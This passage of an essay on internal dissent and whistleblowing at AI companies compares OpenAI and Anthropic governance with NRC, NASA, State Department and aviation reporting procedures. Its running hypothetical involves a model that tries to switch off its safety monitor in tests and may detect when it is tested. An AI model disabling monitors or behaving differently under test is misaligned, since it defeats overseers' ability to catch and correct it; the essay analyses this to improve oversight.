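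xAI's answers are the weakest. It told the institute that its policy covers only breaches of law and doesn't specify any form of retaliation that it forbids. Ruth could not use it to report a reckless but legal release. Meta is hard to compare because the institute has no answers from it, but its record is discouraging. A British member of Parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former policy director, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

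A company's survey answer can also describe broader protection than its policy gives. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "Full", but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. The note is more accurate than the answer, because the 2026 policy lets staff contact such agencies without telling OpenAI first but gives no similar assurance about journalists or evaluators. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators.

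AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their reporting policies. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had done so. One company, which AIWI's founder would not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument is reasonable against a law that lets staff disclose technical details, but it is a poor reason to hide a reporting policy, since a rival learns nothing useful from knowing who receives complaints.

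### Who can overrule OpenAI's executives?

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group from the company's staff. The group reviews test results and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework and recommends what to do, but the leadership decides. If Compliance sent Ruth's logs to the group, its members would understand them, but they work for the chief executive whose decision she disputes.

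The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which appoints its members. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general set for the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can therefore settle the kind of dispute that Compliance is not equipped to judge, without having to find that anyone broke a rule.

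At least one committee member would probably take Ruth's logs seriously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. But under the policy, Compliance decides whether the committee sees a concern. If Compliance closes the case, Ruth would have to write to Christiano or another member without an invitation.

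The foundation's full board can go further by replacing the directors of the business, who can replace the chief executive. Legal power may not be enough, since the old board removed Altman in 2023 but failed to keep him out. A board that acts on staff complaints needs to be able to explain its decision to the rest of the staff, which is difficult if it has promised confidentiality to the people who complained.

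### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who can choose and remove a growing share of its board. That share is now a majority, four of the seven seats. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Unlike OpenAI's committee, they can't order their company to delay a model, but the directors they elect could vote for a delay or for a new chief executive.

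The trustees' other powers are less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a weaker power, the right to advance notice of certain major actions. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) suggests that the two accounts may be compatible, because once the trustees know about a plan, they can try to stop it through their directors. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public when loops wrote, so employees could not check which account was right.

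An empty seat can weaken the trustees considerably. In early October 2026 they had filled three of their four seats on the board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. According to loops, the chief executive breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split three to three over a risky release. If he had sat out a vote on his own conduct, the Trust's three directors would have outnumbered his sister and the investors' representative.

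After Anthropic sells shares to the public, its founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders are left in the company that holds it. This arrangement offers little reassurance to an employee whose complaint is about the founders, though they may well guard the mission better than outside investors would.

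Under Anthropic's registration statement, staff other than the founders will also get a class of shares with no economic value and a vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If the founders need the employees' votes for that, staff can protect the Trust by withholding their votes, but they can't use them to make the Trust act on a complaint.

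The trustees would also need help to judge a complaint. In October they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair, since none of the four is known for work on alignment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings and let them request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. They could use those powers to get an expert opinion on logs like Ruth's. But the company gives the briefings, so a concern that executives have dismissed may never come up. Staff have no well-publicised right to take a complaint directly to the trustees.

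The empty seat raises another doubt about the trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious reason to hire a capable person it already knew. But a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it, even if he owns no shares. Anthropic could remove this doubt by making trustees wait a few years before joining the company.

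Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names both). The Trust elected both to the board. Ruth might do better to write to them than to the trustees, because directors can question the executives at the next board meeting.

### Can a report really be anonymous?

OpenAI tells staff that it cannot see the technical data that would identify Integrity Line users. That protects Ruth from a curious administrator, but the content of her report may still give her away. Suppose 12 people know about the four failed runs, and only Ruth has argued openly against the release. If her manager thinks she is ten times as likely to have written the report as each of the other 11, he should put the chance that she did at 10/21, or about 48%. If 400 people knew about the runs,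 the same reasoning would give about 2%.

The manager is more likely to be wrong than right in the small group, and an innocent colleague may suffer for it. The investigator can help by asking the whole team for all its failed runs, not just those four. Ruth can protect herself by leaving out details only she knows, though her report will then be harder to investigate.

OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 version omits that ban. OpenAI still promises to respect requests for anonymity and forbids retaliation, so it may have considered the old sentence unnecessary, but it could easily restore it.

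The ban would be more reassuring now because of a February 2026 report in The Information. As AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises it, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it searched the company's files to work out who had access to the leaked information. The account rests mainly on one anonymous source. It concerns leaks to the press, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI used the tool on someone who reported a concern internally.

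Such a tool could find people when few employees knew all the secrets in an article. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an article contains two secret facts, each known to 50 of them. If knowing one fact were unrelated to knowing the other, only 0.5 people on average would know both, so anyone who did would stand out. In practice, people on the same team often read the same documents, so perhaps 30 people would know both facts. The tool could not identify which of them had talked to a reporter.

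OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding someone who leaks secrets, and searching files by machine may intrude less than having a security officer read everyone's email. But the same search would work just as well for finding out who wrote an anonymous complaint. Security investigators at OpenAI also receive misconduct reports, so the people who look for leakers and the people who hear complaints may sit in the same department. A company could reassure staff by keeping complaints out of the tool's reach and having someone outside the security team check how the tool is used.

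AIWI warns that reporting internally can be riskier than going straight to a regulator. It cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same 100 people and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (25%) and 1 of the 25 who first went outside (4%). But the two figures describe different groups, so the real gap could be much smaller. Part of the gap may also exist because employers often don't know who went to a regulator.

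### Why many complaints can be a good sign

A rise in complaints may mean that staff are reporting more of a company's problems, though an executive may take it as evidence that the company is getting worse. Suppose two companies each have 20 safety problems. If staff report ten of them at the first company and two at the second, the second will look safer on a chart of complaints, but its leaders won't know about 18 of its problems.

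Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested this idea in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX, the provider that Anthropic uses, gave them data on more than a million internal reports from over 900 publicly traded US companies. They compared how actively each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and government fines the company later faced. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

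This is probably because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But Stubben and Welch could not assign reporting systems at random. A well-run company may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits, without the complaints preventing the lawsuits. All the companies had also chosen to pay for a reporting system, so they may differ from companies that had not.

The findings apply only loosely to Ruth's case. Most reports to such systems concern ordinary matters such as harassment, theft or accounting, where an investigator can usually find out what happened. Lawsuits and fines are common enough for researchers to count, but a company may never have had a catastrophe of the kind Ruth fears, so nobody could measure whether more reports make one less likely. The research does support the more modest conclusion that executives shouldn't treat few reports as proof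 that all is well.

A busy hotline doesn't prove that a company is healthy, because staff may be reporting more only because more is going wrong. Leaders need other figures to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more trust or more problems. If the share of anonymous reports falls while the total rises, staff probably trust the system more. If most reports come from people who have already told a manager and got nowhere, managers are failing to deal with complaints. A company could also ask people a year after they report whether doing so has harmed their careers.

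AIWI wants companies to publish such results as well as their policies. A researcher deciding whether to report would learn more from knowing, for example, that 40 colleagues had reported and 38 still worked there than from another paragraph forbidding retaliation. A company with only three complaints in a year might have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying people. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally, and AIWI notes that the company has already shared some information about the system's use with METR.

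## Which procedures let staff object without harm to themselves or the company?

OpenAI's Compliance team can close Ruth's case without deciding whether her risk estimate is better than the chief executive's. Some other organisations whose mistakes can kill people require someone to answer the objection itself.

### Nuclear safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors use it to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. In 2006 the NRC added a quicker "non-concurrence" process for objecting to drafts.

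Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (NRC, 2023), an employee who objects to an agency position describes that position, her alternative, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. Three people normally review the objection, one of them from a list she can supply. The chair is usually a senior official from another office and can't be her boss or her boss's boss. The reviewers should ignore her motives, and they first agree with her on a written summary of the dispute so that they don't answer an easier question than the one she asked.

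The reviewers only advise. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. Employees can then appeal to the agency's top career official. The 2023 rules allowed 135 business days for the decision and 77 for an appeal, or almost ten months in total.

Filing an objection does not automatically suspend the disputed decision. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, but the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Staff formally objected. The recommended time for deciding such cases was then 120 days, and most of those between 2005 and 2013 had taken 200 to 300 days, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the Project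 On Government Oversight. The 62 days were therefore likely to run out before anyone answered the objection.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool directs more effort to objections that matter more for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended faster decisions. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and nobody wanted to spend years on those. That is a fair reason to hurry, but the two trials he cited, which averaged 7.5 days, both used the process for drafts. They are weak evidence that reviewers can settle a hard dispute over an established position in four weeks.

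Objections sometimes change what the NRC does. In 2019 an employee objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel and lost. He appealed, and the agency clarified its policies and commended him. Such results are not uncommon, according to POGO, but staff filed few objections between 2010 and 2018, about three differing opinions and 15 non-concurrences a year.

The NRC has a worse record of protecting objectors. In one survey, about three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after they objected, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views (Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014)). In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions, every respondent reported some harm.

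These surveys record what objectors believed happened to them, and few people replied. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains the agency's study of reprisals, omits the number of replies because it was small enough to identify people. The inspector general confirmed that several objectors' ratings fell right after they filed, but could not show that the objections were the cause. Across the whole staff, the share who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, so an agency can evidently become more open while the few people who use its most formal procedure still feel punished.

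### NASA after Columbia

When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam struck its wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Engineering authorities get their power through the agency's chief engineer, not the project manager, so an engineer with a concern can take it to someone who isn't responsible for launching on time.

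Technical authorities also guide the process that NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) calls Formal Dissent. The objector must specifically request the process, and the objection must have a sound rationale and be important enough for senior managers to review (NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*). An engineer who would have chosen differently but can accept the decision does not qualify. The two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and their separate positions. A manager then decides, and the objector can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator, as at least two people have done.

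NASA sets no deadline, and two cases that one safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. Work on the disputed decision usually stops in the meantime, but a manager can go ahead by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. An AI company could sensibly copy this rule. Ruth could then delay a release only until the chief executive signed a document accepting responsibility for the risk. The document would include his estimate that the chance of disaster is 0.3%, and he should be willing to sign it if he believes that figure.

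In its training slides, NASA says dissent has led to many changes that improved safety. Outsiders can't check this, because the records are scattered among the agency's centres and nobody counts the cases. New rules didn't change the culture at once either. In 2005, members of the group that assessed NASA's preparations to fly again described "persistent cultural symptoms" in observations that SpaceRef published.

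The process also can't settle a dispute with someone above the Administrator. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim Administrator a public letter of "formal dissent" against cuts and other changes that the White House wanted, FLYING reported. Even an Administrator who agreed with the letter could not have overruled the president. Ruth has a similar problem if the last person to hear her appeal is the chief executive.

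### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, requires leaders to reply but not to investigate. Any employee who is a US citizen can send a message to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. The staff have two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 to give a substantive answer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). The policy that the employee objects to continues while the staff prepare their answer.

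Berndt and Holzer report in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the department holds 404 old messages and that staff sent almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. Most remain secret. The Congressional Research Service found that the few public ones rarely changed policy, although a 1992 message on Bosnia may have helped bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later. Berndt, a department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, argue that a message can influence how leaders think about a problem years later, even if it fails at the time. That is plausible, but a channel's managers would probably believe it anyway, and the secrecy makes it hard to test.

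One diplomat, Joseph Cassidy, used the channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq. He recalls no formal reply, but much later he heard informally that his memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". If an AI company promised Ruth only a reply, it might send her a polite one after the model was on sale.

The department's rules prohibit reprisals, but the penalties have been light. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and Smith received a reprimand but kept her job. In 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. After the message leaked, the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

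In 2025 ten officers used the State Department's dissent channel to object to the dismantling of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, but the dismantling went ahead. One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. An AI company could guard against such denials by giving every objector a dated receipt and sending the board a list of the objections filed.

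### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and hazards to NASA. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has no power to punish pilots. Analysts remove identifying details, add reports to a public database and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. Filing a report doesn't itself stop flights or oblige anyone to give the reporter a decision.

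A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it doesn't bind the pilot's employer. It gives people a selfish reason to admit mistakes, which probably helps explain why NASA has received more than two million reports. Alerts based on these reports have prompted corrections to charts, procedures and equipment, though nobody can count how many crashes they have prevented.

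Ruth's four failed runs are a near miss of this kind, and other companies may be training models that behave the same way. A neutral body that collected such reports from every company could spot the pattern, but it would struggle to keep the reports anonymous. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of one unusual test might identify the team that ran it. Reporting would also not settle whether Ruth should release her model, so a company would still need a procedure for dissent.

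### Sincere and assigned dissent

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that assigning a devil's advocate to argue against each release, instead of relying on staff to object, would probably be less useful than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of the three. In a related experiment, Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held.

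This is probably because people can dismiss an argument more easily when they know the speaker doesn't have to believe it. However, these were short laboratory tasks, and groups that produce more ideas don't necessarily make the right decision. Assigned critics are also better than none. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus.

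AI companies use red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Nemeth's results matter little for most of that work. If a red team gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the result is just as alarming whether or not the team wanted to find it. The results matter more when a company asks a red team to argue that a release is unsafe, because executives may discount a case that somebody wrote because they were assigned to. A company would do better to include people who actually doubt the release, like Ruth, and to collect their estimates before the meeting. It should also keep the assigned critics, since everyone who doubts the release may already have resigned.

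### Proposals for AI companies

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, asked companies to accept four principles. Axios reported that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Under the letter's first principle, companies would not forbid criticism about risks or take away critics' vested pay. Some former staff will probably then spread unfair claims, and executives can object to the principle for that reason, but OpenAI released most of its former staff from bans on criticism in 2024 and kept growing very fast.

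The signers also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. But reviewers often need to question the person who raised a technical concern. The NRC excludes fully anonymous filings from its process, though a manager who knows the objector's identity can file for them and relay questions and answers. That seems a good compromise for an AI company.

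Another principle would let staff raise risks openly, including with the public, if they protect trade secrets. Staff and executives will disagree about what counts as a secret, as OpenAI does with the three researchers it dismissed, so the company would have to define the term in advance, preferably with examples.

The most controversial principle would forbid retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. An executive can fairly object that each employee would decide for herself when a process had failed, so the most alarmed person would decide for everyone. A deadline for a reasoned answer would make this less arbitrary. The process would have failed if the company missed the deadline, but not if it answered in time and rejected the employee's argument. OpenAI replied to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and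 its Safety and Security Committee, neither of which came with such a deadline.

**An ombudsperson** would hear concerns in confidence, advise staff and take serious cases to the board. Someone with no power to decide anything may only give worried employees a person to talk to, but the ombudsperson could also file objections for employees who want to stay anonymous and tell the board when executives miss a deadline. The ombudsperson would still depend on the company for a salary. The board could reduce that dependence by appointing the ombudsperson for a fixed term that only the board could end early.

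**Outside evaluators** with access like an employee's could check a concern without relying on the executives' account. METR and Redwood Research called their investigation of the Hugging Face attack "brief", and many people in AI safety asked for wider access afterwards, NPR reported. But wider access also increases what an evaluator could leak. The evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company that can end its access, and it doesn't know the model as well as the people who built it. The company could reduce these problems by agreeing to a fixed term of access and letting the evaluators report directly to the board.

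**Elected staff representatives** would give employees a voice that leaders couldn't simply ignore. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of most companies with more than 2,000 staff, although shareholders can choose the chair if the board disagrees, and the chair can break a tie. A union could also bargain for a procedure that the company couldn't withdraw at will. But staff may want the wrong thing. In 2023, when a share sale was pending, most OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and elected representatives would probably have supported his return too. Representatives might defend Ruth's right to object and still vote against the delay she wants. A company could therefore give them power over how it treats objectors but leave decisions about the model to people with the relevant expertise.

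**Equity terms** could reduce how much money staff lose when they quit or are dismissed. If Ruth's $4 million of shares vested every month from the start, she would keep about $333,000 after four months instead of nothing. The company could also let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff. It could give anyone it dismissed for a protected objection an extra year of vesting, which would be worth $1 million to Ruth. Executives would object that shares exist partly to make people stay, and that someone about to be dismissed for poor work could file a complaint to collect the money. The company should therefore pay only after an independent finding of retaliation. Making it easier to leave also has the drawback Hirschman identified, that the most worried people may leave sooner.

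### Ruth's objection from start to finish

Suppose Ruth's company adopts the best parts of these procedures. Her model is due for release in three weeks, on business day 15. The chance of a leak shown in the table is based on an illustrative 0.5% chance that each new person who sees the evidence will leak it, independently of the others.

| Step | Finished by | Extra delay | New people who see the evidence | Chance that at least one leaks it |
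|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth files her opinion and the ombudsperson screens it | Day 2 | None | 2 | 1.0% |
| Three reviewers examine the logs | Day 10 | None | 3 | 1.5% |
| The chief executive answers | Day 13 | None | 0 | 0% |
| The board's safety committee hears an appeal | Day 20 | 1 week | 5 | 2.5% |
| A regulator hears a second appeal | Day 30 | 2 weeks | 10 | 4.9% |

Ruth writes two pages describing the four failed runs, her doubts about the retraining, and her 3% estimate. She asks for a month of tests by people who didn't train the model. She says where the logs are stored but doesn't attach copies, so a leak would reveal less. The ombudsperson and an assistant check that the concern is new and serious, and give her a dated receipt.

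The board's safety committee chooses three reviewers. At the NRC, someone from another office can lead the review, but everyone at Ruth's company ultimately works for the chief executive. The committee therefore hires a chair from outside, takes one reviewer from Ruth's list, and picks an employee who had no part in training the model. The reviewers first agree with Ruth on which question to answer. Then they remove the clues that the model could use to detect the test, and run the test 300 times.

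In 300 tasks, the model tries to switch off the monitor once. That is about a sixth of the original rate, so the retraining seems to have helped, though one failure is too few to measure the rate precisely. At that rate, the model would still make more than 3,000 attempts in a million similar tasks. The reviewers put the chance of disaster at 1%, between Ruth's figure and the chief executive's, and recommend the month of tests.

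The chief executive has three days to reply in writing. He accepts the new result but refuses the delay, because the monitor stopped the attempt and he expects a less careful rival to release its model first. Ruth thinks this is wrong, but because he has given his reasons, she can ask what evidence he has about the rival and whether the monitor would stop a more skilful attempt.

Ruth appeals, and the release waits a week while the committee questions her and the chief executive. That week could cost a company with Anthropic's revenue and growth up to $0.7 billion, by the rough method used earlier for a six-week pause. The committee could order the tests, release the model to a few customers first, or agree with the chief executive. Suppose it agrees with him. He signs a statement accepting the risk, and Ruth appeals to a regulator.

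In California that last step would only partly work today. SB 53 would probably protect Ruth if she took her concern to the Attorney General, but it doesn't give the Attorney General power to stop the release. The company would have to promise to wait, or a legislature would have to require it to. The regulator would also need staff who understand the logs and a secure place to read them. Ruth should give the regulator the test results, and the training method only if the regulator needs it.

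If the company waits for both appeals, it loses three weeks and up to $2.1 billion in revenue. If the procedure leads to changes that halve the risk, it prevents 150 expected deaths by Ruth's estimate, at a cost of $14 million each. That is close to the value the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death when it assesses safety rules. By the chief executive's estimate, the changes prevent 15 expected deaths, at $140 million each. So he could honestly think three weeks is too long, even if he cares about the deaths as much as she does. But the lost revenue overstates the cost to society, because much of it would only arrive later or go to another company. The company can also avoid the delay by asking for objections a month earlier.

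The chance that at least one of the 20 new people leaks the evidence is about 9.5%, but the procedure may still lower the total risk by making Ruth less likely to go to a journalist. Suppose she has a 20% chance of doing so if she has nowhere else to go, and a 5% chance if she gets a fair hearing. The total chance of a leak is then about 14% with the procedure and 20% without it. If she would never have gone to a journalist, the procedure only adds risk. The company should therefore give the reviewers access on its own secure computers and record who opens the files.

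If executives control the reviewers, the review fails and damages every later step. The chief executive could shape the conclusion without dictating it by choosing reviewers who want a promotion, narrowing the question, or giving them so little computing time that they can't disguise the tests. The directors and the regulator would then read a report that found no problem.

Such a review can be worse than none. Suppose one objection in five is correct, and independent reviewers support 80% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones. If they reject Ruth's objection, the chance that she is right falls from 20% to about 6%. If the reviewers instead reject every objection to please the chief executive, their decision provides no information and the chance stays at 20%. Directors who believe these reviewers are independent will still think it is about 6%, so they will be much less worried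 about the release than they should be.

The directors can protect themselves by choosing and paying the reviewers, receiving the report at the same time as the chief executive, and letting Ruth show them the logs directly. They can also check how often reviewers support objectors. If one objection in five were correct and the reviewers were as good as in this example, they would reject ten objections in a row only about 2% of the time.

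Directors and regulators can lose their independence too. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* describes how President Trump dismissed a member of the NRC, replaced its chair and made it submit its draft rules to the White House for review. A careful panel of engineers can't fix that, because the officials above it make the final decision. That risk is a good reason to give Ruth more than one place to appeal.

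Ruth also needs protection after the case closes, when her manager next rates her work. Someone outside her reporting line should compare her ratings and projects for the next two years with those of similar colleagues who did not object, and tell the board about any unexplained drop. The NRC's inspector general found such drops but could not say what had caused them. A company has a better chance of finding the cause if it starts checking on the day Ruth files.
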